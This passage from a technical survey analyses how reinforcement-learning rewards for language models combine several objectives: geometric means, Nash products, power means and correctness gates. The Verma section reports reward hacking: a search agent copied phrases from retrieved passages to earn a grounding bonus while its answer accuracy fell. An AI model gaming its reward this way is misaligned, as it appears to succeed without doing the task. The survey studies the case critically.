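> R̄ = (R − lowest R in the group)/(highest R − lowest R + 10⁻⁸).

A floor of 0.0001 replaces any lower value. The reward is then the weighted geometric mean

> r = R̃₁^w₁ · R̃₂^w₂ · R̃₃^w₃ · R̃₄^w₄,

where R̃ is the rescaled score after the floor and the weights sum to one. Finally, training standardizes r within the group, as in GRPO.

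This min-max scaling removes the arbitrary zero point and scale of each reward model, but it also removes any absolute standard. Three slates that score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 on an objective are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, and so are three that score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14. The rule therefore penalizes a slate for being last in its group, whether or not its score is adequate, and the best slate in a uniformly bad group still gets a 1.

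The penalty for being last can be severe. With four equally weighted objectives, a slate that is last on clicks and first on everything else gets a reward of 0.1. It loses to a slate with a rescaled score of 0.2 on every objective, even if the difference in predicted clicks is tiny. Smaller groups would make this worse, because in a group of four with four objectives, each slate could be last on something. But if all the slates tie on an objective, they all get the floor, and the common factor cancels when training standardizes the rewards.

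Relative scoring works better for a shop's clicks than for a safety requirement. No particular number of clicks counts as adequate, and the shop wants each slate to do better than the alternatives. For harmlessness, relative scoring has the same weakness as a percentile reference, because the least harmful response in a dangerous group still scores well. The comparison group also comes from the model being trained, so the standard changes as the model does. C-MORAL's sigmoid avoids this because its targets depend only on the original molecule, but C-MORAL's GDPO variant reintroduces relative scoring by standardizing each property within the group.

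The ByteDance team compared its method with other ways of combining the rewards. The table gives the average difference over three days between the reward model scores of the new slates and those of the slates that the company's previous system had shown to customers.

| Training method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | +6.8% | +1.2% | −4.0% |
| GRPO | +7.5% | +26.1% | +20.6% |
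| GDPO | +14.9% | +25.2% | +10.5% |
| Geometric mean | +7.7% | +31.3% | +28.7% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, while GDPO gained almost twice as much on clicks. The team says results varied too much between days for a statistically significant ranking of the methods. The comparison also has no version that adds up the same min-max scores, so part of the geometric mean's lead over GRPO could come from the rescaling.

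The team also tested the complete system on real customers for a week. Compared with the previous system, sales value per user rose by 2.63% and the repurchase rate by 2.03%. This is stronger evidence that the system works than reward model scores are, but the test doesn't show how much the geometric mean contributed, because the new system replaced the whole process of assembling slates.

*OneTrans-GSR* states that geometric aggregation guarantees neither improvement on every objective nor Pareto optimality. The first limitation arises because a geometric mean of positive scores still lets a high score compensate for a low one. The second arises partly because training only approaches the highest possible mean, and uses scores that are relative to a sample and flat below the floor. An output with the highest possible geometric mean of positive scores would be Pareto optimal, because any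 output that was better on one score and no worse on the rest would have a higher mean. The shop also shows customers the slate to which the model assigns the highest probability among those it generates, not the one with the highest reward.

The system enforces its strictest requirements, such as limits on repeated products, while the model generates a slate, rather than through the geometric mean. It makes forbidden items impossible to select and discouraged ones less likely. In one comparison, a model that learned business rules through an extra training reward broke the rules on the mix of content types at a rate of 3.08%, compared with 0.11% when the rules applied only during generation.

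## The Nash product and where the multiplication takes place

A geometric mean multiplies the scores that a single output receives on different criteria. Economists also multiply people's utilities to decide how to divide gains among them, and several recent training methods are named after Nash because of that work. But Nash's theory multiplies averages over a lottery, and a model can have high average scores across its outputs even if no single output meets every criterion.

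### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked how two people should share the gains from cooperating. Each person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change that person's preferences. Nash could therefore set both utilities to zero at the outcome without cooperation, but each person's scale is still arbitrary.

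He then required the agreement to meet three conditions:

- No available bargain is better for both people.
- If the two would choose a bargain from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.
- If their positions are symmetric, both get the same utility.

Only one rule meets these conditions whatever scales the two utilities have. It chooses the bargain that maximizes

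> (u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities without cooperation and neither person loses.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the bargain with the highest product gives each person a gain of 1. If another available bargain had gains that added up to more than 2, a lottery between it and (1, 1), with enough weight on (1, 1), would have a product above 1, which contradicts 1 being the highest. All the bargains therefore fit inside a symmetric square in which (1, 1) is the best equal split. The first and third conditions select (1, 1) from the square, and the second implies that (1, 1) is also the choice from the original set.

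In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56.

Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, applied the Nash product to a whole society. They assumed an "origin", one of the worst states for everyone, and proved that the Nash function satisfies several criteria for rational social choices. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used four different axioms and derived a different unique solution, so the product isn't the only principled way to settle a bargain.

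### Scale and baseline

As with a geometric mean, doubling every gain on one criterion doesn't change how the Nash product ranks outputs, which helps when separately trained reward models have different spreads. Scale can still affect training under a KL penalty. If the utility is the product, multiplying one criterion's gains by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight λ by ten. Using the logarithm of the product as the utility avoids this, because the factor becomes an added constant and cancels.

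The baseline has a much larger effect. Using the score of a reference response removes the arbitrary shift C(x), as in the log-sigmoid transform, but the choice of response can reverse the ranking:

| Baseline on both criteria | Scores (4, 4) | Scores (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | −1 × 7 = −7 |
| 0 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 × 9 = 9 |
| −10 | 14 × 14 = 196 | 11 × 19 = 209 |

With a very low baseline, the Nash product ranks outputs almost as a sum of the scores does. If the baseline is −D, a score r gives a gain of D + r. When D is large compared with r, log(D + r) is close to log D + r/D, which is linear in r, so a high score can make up for a low one. "One of the worst states for everyone" is therefore a poor baseline for a logical AND if the worst responses are far below an acceptable level.

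A higher baseline is stricter but creates negative gains. A response that falls short of the baseline by 2 on one criterion and by 3 on the other would have a product of +6. This can't happen in Nash's theory, because either person would refuse such a bargain. In training, the model will sometimes produce such responses, so the developer needs a floor for low scores or a separate rule for failures.

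### Criteria as bargaining parties

Nash's conditions suit bargaining between two people, whose utilities have no common unit and who can each walk away. The symmetry condition expresses their equal bargaining skill. Helpfulness and harmlessness, however, are aims of the same developer, who may be able to say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Under the plain product, doubling the gain in friendliness offsets halving the gain in harmlessness, however much more the developer cares about harm. Raising each gain to its own power can reflect that difference, but then the developer has to choose weights again.

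The power to walk away is a better fit because the developer can always have the model refuse, which makes a refusal a natural "no agreement" outcome. A refusal scores low on helpfulness, so nearly any real answer is a gain over that baseline. Its harmlessness score may be too high a baseline, though. A canned refusal is about as harmless as a response can be, so many good answers would have a gain near or below zero. The harmlessness baseline would instead have to be the lowest acceptable score, and choosing that score requires a judgement about safety that bargaining theory can't supply.

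### Three objectives

Let s₁ and s₂ be an output's gains on two criteria, neither of them negative. A developer can combine them in at least three ways:

- **Expected sum of logs:** the average of log s₁ + log s₂ over the model's outputs.
- **Expected product:** the average of s₁ · s₂ over the model's outputs.
- **Product of averages:** the average of s₁ multiplied by the average of s₂.

The expected sum of logs and the expected product both assign a reward to each output, whereas the product of averages assigns a value only to the whole policy, meaning the model's distribution of outputs.

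Nash's solution is a product of averages, because his utilities apply to lotteries. He explicitly allows a fair bargain in which chance decides which of the two people gains. That can be reasonable when both want the same indivisible prize, since each has a fair chance of getting it. It is less reasonable for a chatbot, because someone who gets a harmful answer isn't helped by someone else getting a harmless one.

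Suppose one policy produces outputs scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always produces outputs scoring (0.4, 0.4). The first policy averages 0.5 on each criterion, so its product of averages is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the second. But each of the first policy's outputs scores 0 on one criterion, so its expected product is 0, while the second policy's is still 0.16.

The gap between the two objectives is the covariance of the scores, which measures whether high scores on the two criteria tend to occur together:

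> average of (s₁ · s₂) = (average of s₁) · (average of s₂) + covariance.

For the alternating policy, the covariance is −0.25, which cancels the entire product of averages.

The product of averages also turns out to be a weighted sum in disguise. A small change to the policy changes the objective by the average of s₂ times the change in the average of s₁, plus the same expression with the criteria swapped. Each output therefore in effect earns

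> (average of s₂) · s₁ + (average of s₁) · s₂.

The weights adjust during training so that a criterion that falls behind counts for more, but within any one output, a high score still makes up for a low one at a constant rate. In the alternating policy, both weights are 0.5, so an output scoring (1, 0) gets 0.5 and one scoring (0.4, 0.4) gets only 0.4. Training would therefore have no reason to move towards the balanced output. Nash-MTL, which *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) runs on top of GRPO, instead uses the bargaining to weight each objective's gradient.

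### Why a sum of logs isn't quite a logical AND

The expected sum of logs and the expected product rank single outputs identically but can rank policies differently. Consider two more policies, each producing two kinds of output equally often. The matched policy's outputs score (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1), and the crossed policy's outputs score (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9).

| Policy | Expected sum of logs | Expected product | Product of averages |
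|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating: (1, 0) or (0, 1) | −∞ | 0 | 0.25 |
| Steady: (0.4, 0.4) | −1.83 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Matched: (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1) | −2.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Crossed: (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9) | −2.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Half of the matched policy's outputs are good on both criteria, compared with none of the crossed policy's. Only the expected product distinguishes the two policies: it is 0.41 for the matched policy and 0.09 for the crossed policy.

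The matched and crossed policies both give each criterion an even chance of 0.9 or 0.1, so every additive function f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) ranks them equally, including the weighted sum, the sum of logs and the log-sigmoid sum. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) sets out when a utility function over lotteries can be additive and when it can be multiplicative. An additive function fits a person's preferences only if that person cares about the distribution of scores on each criterion separately, and not about which scores occur together.

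The multiplicative form needs a weaker condition, mutual utility independence. It holds if a person's preferences between lotteries on one criterion, with the other criterion held fixed, don't depend on the level at which the other is fixed. For two criteria with utilities from 0 to 1, this gives

> u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂) · u₁u₂.

Here k₁ is the value of an output that is perfect on the first criterion and as bad as possible on the second, and k₂ is the value of the reverse. If k₁ + k₂ = 1, the product term disappears and the function is additive. If both are zero, only the product remains, and an output that is as bad as possible on either criterion has a value of zero.

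A developer can therefore choose between the rules by deciding how much an output is worth if it succeeds completely on one criterion and fails completely on the other. If this value is the same for both criteria, and each criterion's utility equals its score, the steady policy beats the alternating one only when the value is below about 0.31. A developer might well assign zero to a harmful but very helpful answer, while a correct answer in an unfriendly tone could be worth well over 0.31.

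The tie between the matched and crossed policies is consistent with the derivation of the log-sigmoid sum, which relied on the KL penalty. Suppose the matched policy describes a starting model's two possible responses to one prompt. Ideal training on the sum of logs at λ = 1 multiplies their probabilities by 0.81 and 0.01, so the better response ends up with a probability of about 99%. With the crossed policy, both factors are 0.09, so the relative probabilities don't change. The sum of logs therefore works as intended for choosing among responses to a single prompt.

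The difference matters when one change to the model affects many prompts. Suppose a model can either do well on half its prompts and badly on the rest, or be mediocre on all of them. The sum of logs is higher for the mediocre model (−1.83 versus −2.41), while the expected product is higher for the uneven one (0.41 versus 0.16). If the scores are independent probabilities of being good on each criterion, the expected product is the share of outputs that are good on both. Choosing the model with the higher sum of logs would then give fewer fully good outputs but more protection against very bad ones.

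### Nash welfare in reinforcement learning

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) treat each objective as a user to whom an agent should be fair. They add up each user's rewards over an episode, take the geometric mean across users, and maximize its average over episodes. They chose this over the geometric mean of users' average rewards because that measure can rate a policy as fair even when it is unfair in every episode. Their example resembles the alternating policy above, compared with a steady policy that gives each user just under 0.5.

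For any concave welfare function, average welfare can't exceed the welfare of the averages. This holds for the geometric mean but not for the product without the root. The matched policy has an expected product of 0.41, which is higher than the product of its averages, 0.25. Its expected geometric mean is 0.5, the same as the geometric mean of its averages. Taking the root therefore changes how a rule treats lotteries, but not how it ranks single outputs.

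The multiplication here comes after the rewards have accumulated over an episode. If a developer likewise added up each score over a whole conversation before multiplying, a model could earn its helpfulness score in one turn and its harmlessness score in another. To require both in every response, the developer has to multiply the scores within each turn.

Maximizing average Nash welfare over accumulated rewards is also computationally hard. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, even when the environment involves no chance. Their proof takes the problem of allocating indivisible goods, which was already known to be hard, and turns it into a decision problem in which the agent hands out one item per step. There is an efficient method for maximizing the Nash welfare of average rewards, but that objective can reward a policy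 for outputs that each fail a criterion.

An agent pursuing average welfare also has to remember who has already benefited. In one example, one of n users gets a reward at random, and the agent then chooses one user to leave out while rewarding all the others. With ten users, an agent that remembers the first reward can always leave out the user who received it, so everyone ends up with 1 and average welfare is 1. An agent that ignores the past leaves out that user only a tenth of the time. Otherwise someone gets nothing and the geometric mean is zero, so average welfare is 0.1.

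Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, therefore tracks the rewards each user has received so far. For each action, it estimates every user's future reward separately, adds the rewards already received, and picks the action with the highest welfare. They prove that the estimates converge, but not that the policy is optimal.

Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-Learning in two small simulated worlds, averaging over 50 runs. In one, a taxi serves several routes, and in the other, an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest average Nash welfare in both. The methods it outperformed included a weighted sum whose weights they had tuned for Nash welfare. On the taxi task, no set of weights led to rewards on every route.

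The gathering task also shows the benefit of ignoring scale. With equal values for all three resources, the agent that maximized the weighted sum neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, that agent gathered swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent gathered roughly the same mix in both cases. In practice, the Nash algorithm maximizes a sum of logarithms and adds a small constant to each reward to avoid the logarithm of zero, so its independence from scale is only approximate. It also requires accumulated rewards that are never negative, whereas raw scores from a language model's reward models can be negative.

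### Shifts instead of scales

Park and colleagues combine scores by taking the logarithm of a power mean of exp(score). They list six axioms that this family of rules satisfies: monotonicity, symmetry, continuity, independence of unconcerned agents, translation independence, and the Pigou-Dalton principle, which favours transfers from someone better off to someone worse off. Translation independence means that adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the choice. Adding a constant can change the Nash product's choice, although rescaling the rewards doesn't.

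Translation independence protects only against a shift that is the same for everyone. Under the minimum, which is one end of the family, a response scoring (1, 3) loses to one scoring (2, 1.5). If the first person's reward model added 2 to every score, the scores would be (3, 3) and (4, 1.5), and the other response would win. Reward models trained on separate comparison data have separate arbitrary zero points, so the developer still has to align them. The plain average, in the middle of the family, is the only member whose ranking doesn't change under separate shifts.

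Park and colleagues also mention a bargaining rule from related work by Zhong and colleagues, which subtracts each reward's minimum and multiplies the results. Shifting or rescaling the rewards separately doesn't change which response the rule selects. But the minimum is hard to find because a language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and the worst one may be so bad that the product behaves like a sum. The ByteDance shopping system in effect used the worst of 32 sampled slates as its baseline, so the baseline changed with every sample.

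Combining people's preferences also differs from combining criteria because people can misstate their preferences. In Park and colleagues' example, most annotators give an answer a 20% share of their support and one annotator gives it 60%. Taking the minimum for each answer and rescaling gives it 33%. If the dissenter claims a share of 87% instead, the result becomes 60%, the share the dissenter wanted. Park and colleagues design payments that make honesty the best strategy. Strategic misreporting doesn't arise with criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer combining them doesn't need this part of the theory.

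### Aiming a whole policy at a target

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies a power mean to the policy's average rewards. It defines a target set of all combinations of average scores whose weighted power mean reaches a chosen level c, and minimizes the distance between the policy's averages and that set. Each average includes a deduction for the KL penalty.

Their algorithm replaces this nonlinear problem with a series of weighted sums. In each round, it finds the point in the target set nearest to the current averages and uses the direction to that point as the weights for the next round. Suppose the target is an average of at least 0.5 on each criterion, and the current averages are 0.7 and 0.3. The nearest point is (0.7, 0.5), so the next round puts all the weight on the second criterion.

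In the theoretical version, the final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds, so the objection to the alternating policy applies here too. Without the KL penalty, a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) meets the target of 0.5 on both averages exactly, while the steady policy misses it by 0.14.

The practical version trains one language model per criterion and combines their output probabilities, so it needs no further training when the weights change. For a weighted sum, the ideal combined model multiplies the single-criterion models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Multiplying the probabilities this way corresponds to adding the rewards, so a high reward on one criterion can still compensate for a low reward on another.

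Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2 7B with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They used seven rounds and estimated the averages from 100 training samples. The table gives the distance from the target for harmlessness and helpfulness with p = 0.5. Smaller distances are better. "Averaged models" averages the single-criterion models themselves, "combined probabilities" multiplies their output probabilities with fixed weights, and "per-response rule" trains on the power mean of each response's scores.

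| Weights (harmless, helpful) | Per-response rule | Averaged models | Combined probabilities | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.555 | 0.971 | 0.808 | 0.229 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.459 | 0.666 | 0.079 | 0.051 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.314 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.004 | 0.707 | 0.800 | 0.067 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.526 | 1.153 | 1.137 | 0.184 |

The projection method came closest to the target in every row. In its practical form, it is also a "combined probabilities" model, but it adjusts its weights to reduce that distance. Its lead over the fixed-weight version is therefore evidence for searching for good weights rather than for using a nonlinear rule to judge responses. On harmlessness and humour, the two methods differed much less, and the fixed weights did slightly better in one of five settings.

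The per-response rule's poor results are weak evidence about the logical AND, for two reasons. The distance depends only on averages, so a model gets no credit for meeting both criteria in the same response. The researchers also replaced negative scores with zero, because the power mean needs non-negative inputs. They suggest this removed the training signal wherever a score was negative. A sigmoid or a suitable baseline might have avoided this.

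Xiong and Singh don't test the Nash case, p = 0. Their other setting is the minimum, where they report better performance than training directly on the worst criterion, but their figures are mixed. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two average scores was 0.034 with their method and −0.135 with the alternative. On harmlessness and humour, it was 1.097 with their method and 1.146 with the alternative, so the alternative did better by their own measure.

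### Decorrelating the rewards first

All these rules can count the same quality twice if two criteria overlap. Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues try to correct for this in *GEOMA* (ICLR 2026 listing). According to the abstract, their method first applies "covariance sphering", which makes the rewards uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, and then combines them with Nash welfare or a soft minimum.

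If the first step uses the standard symmetric form of sphering on two standardized scores with correlation ρ, it divides the part they share by √(1 + ρ) and the part on which they differ by √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation | Scores (1, 1) become | Scores (1, −1) become |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (overlapping criteria) | (0.73, 0.73) | (3.16, −3.16) |
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| −0.9 (conflicting criteria) | (3.16, 3.16) | (0.73, −0.73) |

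When criteria overlap, an output that does well on both earns less reward, which reduces the double counting. When they conflict, such an output is rare and earns much more, as a logical AND would require. The drawback, shown in the top right of the table, is that sphering more than triples a disagreement between two reward models that are meant to measure nearly the same thing, and that disagreement may be mostly error.

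Nash welfare needs positive numbers, but sphered scores centre on zero, so about half are negative. Gao and colleagues faced the same difficulty in C-MORAL and used a soft minimum for their standardized scores. GEOMA's abstract doesn't specify how its Nash version makes the scores positive, and the choice could decide whether the rule limits compensation at all. Exponentiating the scores would defeat the purpose, because the geometric mean would then rank outputs by the plain average of their scores, and (1, −1) would tie with (0, 0). GDPO already uses that average, as *RVPO* (2026) points out.

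*RVPO* instead uses a soft minimum, −(1/k) · log(average of exp(−k · score)), which belongs to Park and colleagues' family with an exponent of −k. For scores of 1 and −1, the soft minimum is −0.43 at k = 1 and −0.86 at k = 5, compared with a true minimum of −1.

Gupta and colleagues report that GEOMA outperformed GDPO on mathematical reasoning and tool use. On mathematics, overall accuracy was 1.5% higher on average, and token efficiency was 1.5 times as high. The abstract doesn't separate the effect of decorrelation from that of the aggregation rule, so the gain isn't yet evidence that Nash welfare is better than an average of the same decorrelated scores.

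## Paying secondary rewards only when the answer is correct

Geometric means and Nash products treat all criteria alike, so failure on any one of them reduces the value of success on the others. A gate makes one criterion, usually the correctness of the answer, a condition for earning credit on the rest. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes adding a gate to the reward for a search agent after a weighted sum went wrong. The agent had about 4 billion parameters and answered factual questions by querying a fixed index of Wikipedia.

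### The weighted sum and its collapse

Verma scored each answer by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely its words overlap with those of a reference answer. But two agents can answer equally many questions correctly while one reads the evidence and the other relies on memory, and only the first is likely to cope with facts it hasn't memorized. Verma therefore added four terms for the agent's behaviour:

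> reward = F1 + w₁ · grounding − w₂ · cost − w₃ · redundancy − w₄ · invalid actions.

Grounding compares the words of the answer with the retrieved passages. The three penalties cover the number of searches, repeated or similar queries, and malformed search calls.

When rewards are added together, each one counts whether or not the answer is correct. A wrong answer copied from a retrieved passage still earns the grounding reward, and copying any phrase from the passage is easier than finding the correct one.

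At step 500 of training, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions, averaged across datasets. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the exact-match rate had fallen to about 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when responses became long enough to hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

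Verma calls this reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its reward without doing the task better. The text says the agent learned to "search a lot", but the book's timeline shows about one query per question at step 1,000, with grounding at about 88%. Those figures suggest that the agent instead searched once and took the answer from whatever came back, which would have kept the penalties low and the grounding score high.

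The evidence suggests hacking but doesn't prove it. The training score and the exact-match rate come from different questions, so an agent that overfitted its training questions could produce the same pattern. The timeline also gives no sample sizes, and the project's early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset. If all six datasets were that size, each average would have a margin of error of about 6 points, nearly as large as the drop of 6.9. The second collapse shows that a longer limit wasn't enough to fix the problem, but not that the weighted sum caused it.

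### The correctness gate

Verma argues that new weights would only change which behaviour the agent exploits, because some mix of behavioural credit would always be available without a correct answer. The replacement changes the form of the reward. Write aux for the grounding bonus minus the three penalties. The new reward is

> reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · aux,

where σ is the sigmoid. The factor F1 · σ(F1) is the gate. It has no learned parameters and is the same function as SiLU, or Swish, which neural networks use between layers.

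For several F1 scores, the table shows the gate and the total reward for a well-behaved agent (aux = 0.4) and a badly behaved one (aux = −0.4). Both aux values are illustrative.

| F1 | Gate | Share of maximum | Reward, aux = 0.4 | Reward, aux = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 7% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.172 | 24% | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 43% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
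| 0.7 | 0.468 | 64% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 100% | 1.29 | 0.71 |

Under the weighted sum, a completely wrong but well-behaved answer would get 0.4, more than the 0.3 for a badly behaved answer with an F1 of 0.7. With the gate, the wrong answer gets 0 and the mostly right one gets 0.51.

Even with the gate, good behavior can make up for a less correct answer. A well-behaved answer with an F1 of 0.7 gets 0.89, while a badly behaved answer with a perfect F1 gets 0.71. The gate opens gradually as F1 rises, and the sigmoid does little to make it steeper, because σ(F1) only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying aux by F1 alone would have a similar effect.

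Verma prefers this smooth gate to one that jumps from 0 to 1 when the answer is correct, arguing that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, which should make updates more stable, and that it gives nearly correct answers partial credit for good behaviour. The first reason is weak, because algorithms such as GRPO never differentiate the reward, and F1 also changes in jumps, since an answer either contains a word or doesn't.

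The second reason is better. Suppose none of the sampled answers to a question is fully correct, but several are half right. With a 0/1 gate, the F1 term would still give the more accurate ones a higher reward, but grounding and cost would make no difference. The smooth gate lets training distinguish a half-right answer based on evidence from a half-right guess. The drawback is that it also rewards secondary behaviour when the answer is still half wrong.

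### Wrong answers escape the penalties

The gate multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus, so when F1 is zero, an agent that made a dozen malformed, repetitive searches gets the same reward as one that made a single sensible search and narrowly missed. Training discourages both attempts equally if some of the other sampled answers are right, but neither attempt affects training if all of them are completely wrong. Wasteful searching therefore goes unpenalized on the questions the agent finds hardest, though habits it learns on easier questions may carry over.

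Moving the penalties outside the gate could instead teach the agent to give up on hard questions. On a question that the agent always gets wrong, the cost penalty would be one of the few differences between its attempts, and an attempt that doesn't search at all would get the smallest penalty. A developer could safely leave the penalty for malformed calls outside the gate, however, because a malformed call never helps.

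Large penalties create another risk because they apply only to answers with some overlap. The reward equals F1 · (1 + σ(F1) · aux), which turns negative for a perfect answer once aux falls below about −1.37. The perfect answer would then score less than a completely wrong one, which scores 0. The developer can prevent this by capping the total penalty.

The largest limitation, which Verma acknowledges, is that the gate can't shape behaviour if nearly every answer has an F1 of zero. The suggested remedies are to train on good examples first, give partial credit, or start with easier questions. All three aim to produce enough partly correct answers for the secondary rewards to apply.

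### Did the gate stop the hacking?

The chapter that introduces the gate says that "the hacking stopped". The next chapter removes parts of the final design one at a time, and its results support a weaker claim:

| Version | Reported result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed and searched excessively; stopped near step 600 |
| Weighted sum without the gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Constant gate | Worst of the four |
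| Gate without Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy zigzagged |

Clip-Cov changes the training algorithm to keep the model from settling too early on one way of acting. It limits updates on words where training strongly reinforces choices the model already makes confidently. The best version of the agent used both Clip-Cov and the gate.

Training with the weighted sum did not collapse in this experiment, although it had twice before. The run without the gate presumably still used Clip-Cov, because Verma lists removing Clip-Cov as a separate test. The original runs probably did not use it, because it was added only in the fifth version of the agent. Clip-Cov, or another change between versions, is therefore a plausible reason why training did not collapse this time. Verma concludes from the ablations that gating improves the quality of training rather than "bare survival".

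The constant gate also complicates the argument against adjusting weights. If it multiplies aux by a fixed number, it is a weighted sum with different weights. It did worse than the other weighted sum, so the weights seem to have mattered.

These results come from one practitioner, and the table describes them in words, without accuracy figures. Tests of the individual terms are unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty near step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not produced a result. The chapters on the reward don't give the number of random seeds per version. A later chapter is titled "Single Seeds, Honestly", which suggests one run per version. If so, chance could account for some of the differences.

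The size of any improvement is also uncertain. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average exact-match rates of about 30.8% and 23.1%. The weighted sum had reached 26.8% at step 500, which is between these two figures. Verma hasn't resolved the conflict and makes no performance claim from either evaluation.

### SCOPE-RL's bounded product

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, use a stricter gate for mathematics. Software checks the final answer, and a wrong answer gets zero. A correct answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its reasoning:

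> Q = S · Φ · κ.

To compute Q, a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the reasoning into steps and gives each one a single label. A step can be useful, mechanical (correct but routine), redundant, a reversal (backing away from correct reasoning) or an error. S is the share of useful steps. The factor Φ penalizes the other four types:

> Φ = (1 − 0.05 · mechanical) · (1 − 0.20 · redundant) · (1 − 0.25 · reversal) · (1 − 0.40 · error),

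where each word stands for that type's share of the steps. The last factor, κ = 1/(1 + 0.5 · ln(N + 1)), favours solutions with fewer steps, N.

Liu and colleagues chose this form because brevity could make up for poor reasoning in a sum, and a single type of fault could reduce the reward to zero in a pure product. Because every penalty weight is below 1, Φ can't fall below 0.6, even if every step is an error.

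Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps, of which 12 are useful, four mechanical, two redundant, one a reversal and one an error. S is 0.60, Φ is 0.94 and κ is 0.40, so the reward is about 0.22. A rule that required every step to be free of errors would give zero. Replacing the error with a useful step raises the reward by about 11%, mostly by raising S. The penalties in Φ therefore have a small direct effect, because S already falls whenever a step isn't useful. The reward can still reach zero, because S is zero when the judge finds no useful steps.

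#### Creating correct answers before applying the gate

If every response to a problem is wrong, the gate gives them all zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from that problem. A plain right-or-wrong reward also gives no signal when every response is correct, but the gated reward still can, because the quality scores of correct responses can differ.

Liu and colleagues handle the failures in a separate first stage. If fewer than half of a group's eight responses are correct, the model tries again with the problem broken into sub-questions, but without seeing their answers. A sub-question earns credit only if the model has answered it and all the earlier ones correctly. With four sub-questions, each credited answer earns 0.125, and the final answer earns another 0.5 if all four were right. A model that answers the first two correctly and misses the third gets 0.25, even if its later answers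 are correct.

This is also a chain of gates, but the first one is easier to pass. Two attempts that fail to solve the whole problem can earn different rewards if one gets further through the sequence. The second stage starts from the resulting model, returns to the original problems and applies the quality score to correct answers.

#### What each stage contributed

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Instruct after training on the DAPO-Math dataset. Accuracy is an average over four mathematics and science tests. Each of the last three rows gives results with one factor removed from the second stage.

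| Training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on final answers only | 55.80% | 56.79% | 6,936 |
| First stage only | 65.86% | 60.73% | 6,948 |
| Both stages | 66.35% | 64.52% | 5,815 |
| No useful-step factor (S) | 58.81% | 58.84% | 4,281 |
| No penalty factor (Φ) | 60.86% | 61.00% | 5,328 |
| No length factor (κ) | 63.33% | 62.37% | 7,882 |

Nearly all the accuracy gain came from the first stage. The second stage mainly shortened the reasoning and raised the share of useful steps. On a second dataset, Big-Math, the second stage added 2.4 points of accuracy. Mixing the two stages from the start gave only 60.98% on DAPO-Math, which supports getting correct answers first and refining them later.

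Each of the three incomplete rewards left the model less accurate than the first-stage model it started from, so a correctness gate doesn't guarantee that training preserves correctness. One reason may be the way GRPO standardizes rewards. Suppose eight responses are all correct, but seven score 0.25 for quality and one scores 0.05. The low-scoring response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if its answer were wrong and scored zero, so training would discourage it just as strongly.

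The 5.5-point drop without Φ is surprisingly large for a factor that changes most rewards so little. Standardization can magnify small differences, and random variation between runs could also contribute. The second-stage experiments show that this combination worked well, but they don't compare it with a sum of the same factors or a product in which one fault can zero the reward, so they don't test whether bounding the penalties was necessary.

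The quality measurements have better support. Liu and colleagues evaluated the trained models with a different judge, Gemini-3-flash-preview. They also asked three experts to compare 200 pairs of correct solutions, and the experts preferred the SCOPE-RL solution overall to the one from ordinary GRPO in 70.5% of comparisons.

### Multiplied rewards in DeepSeekMath-V2

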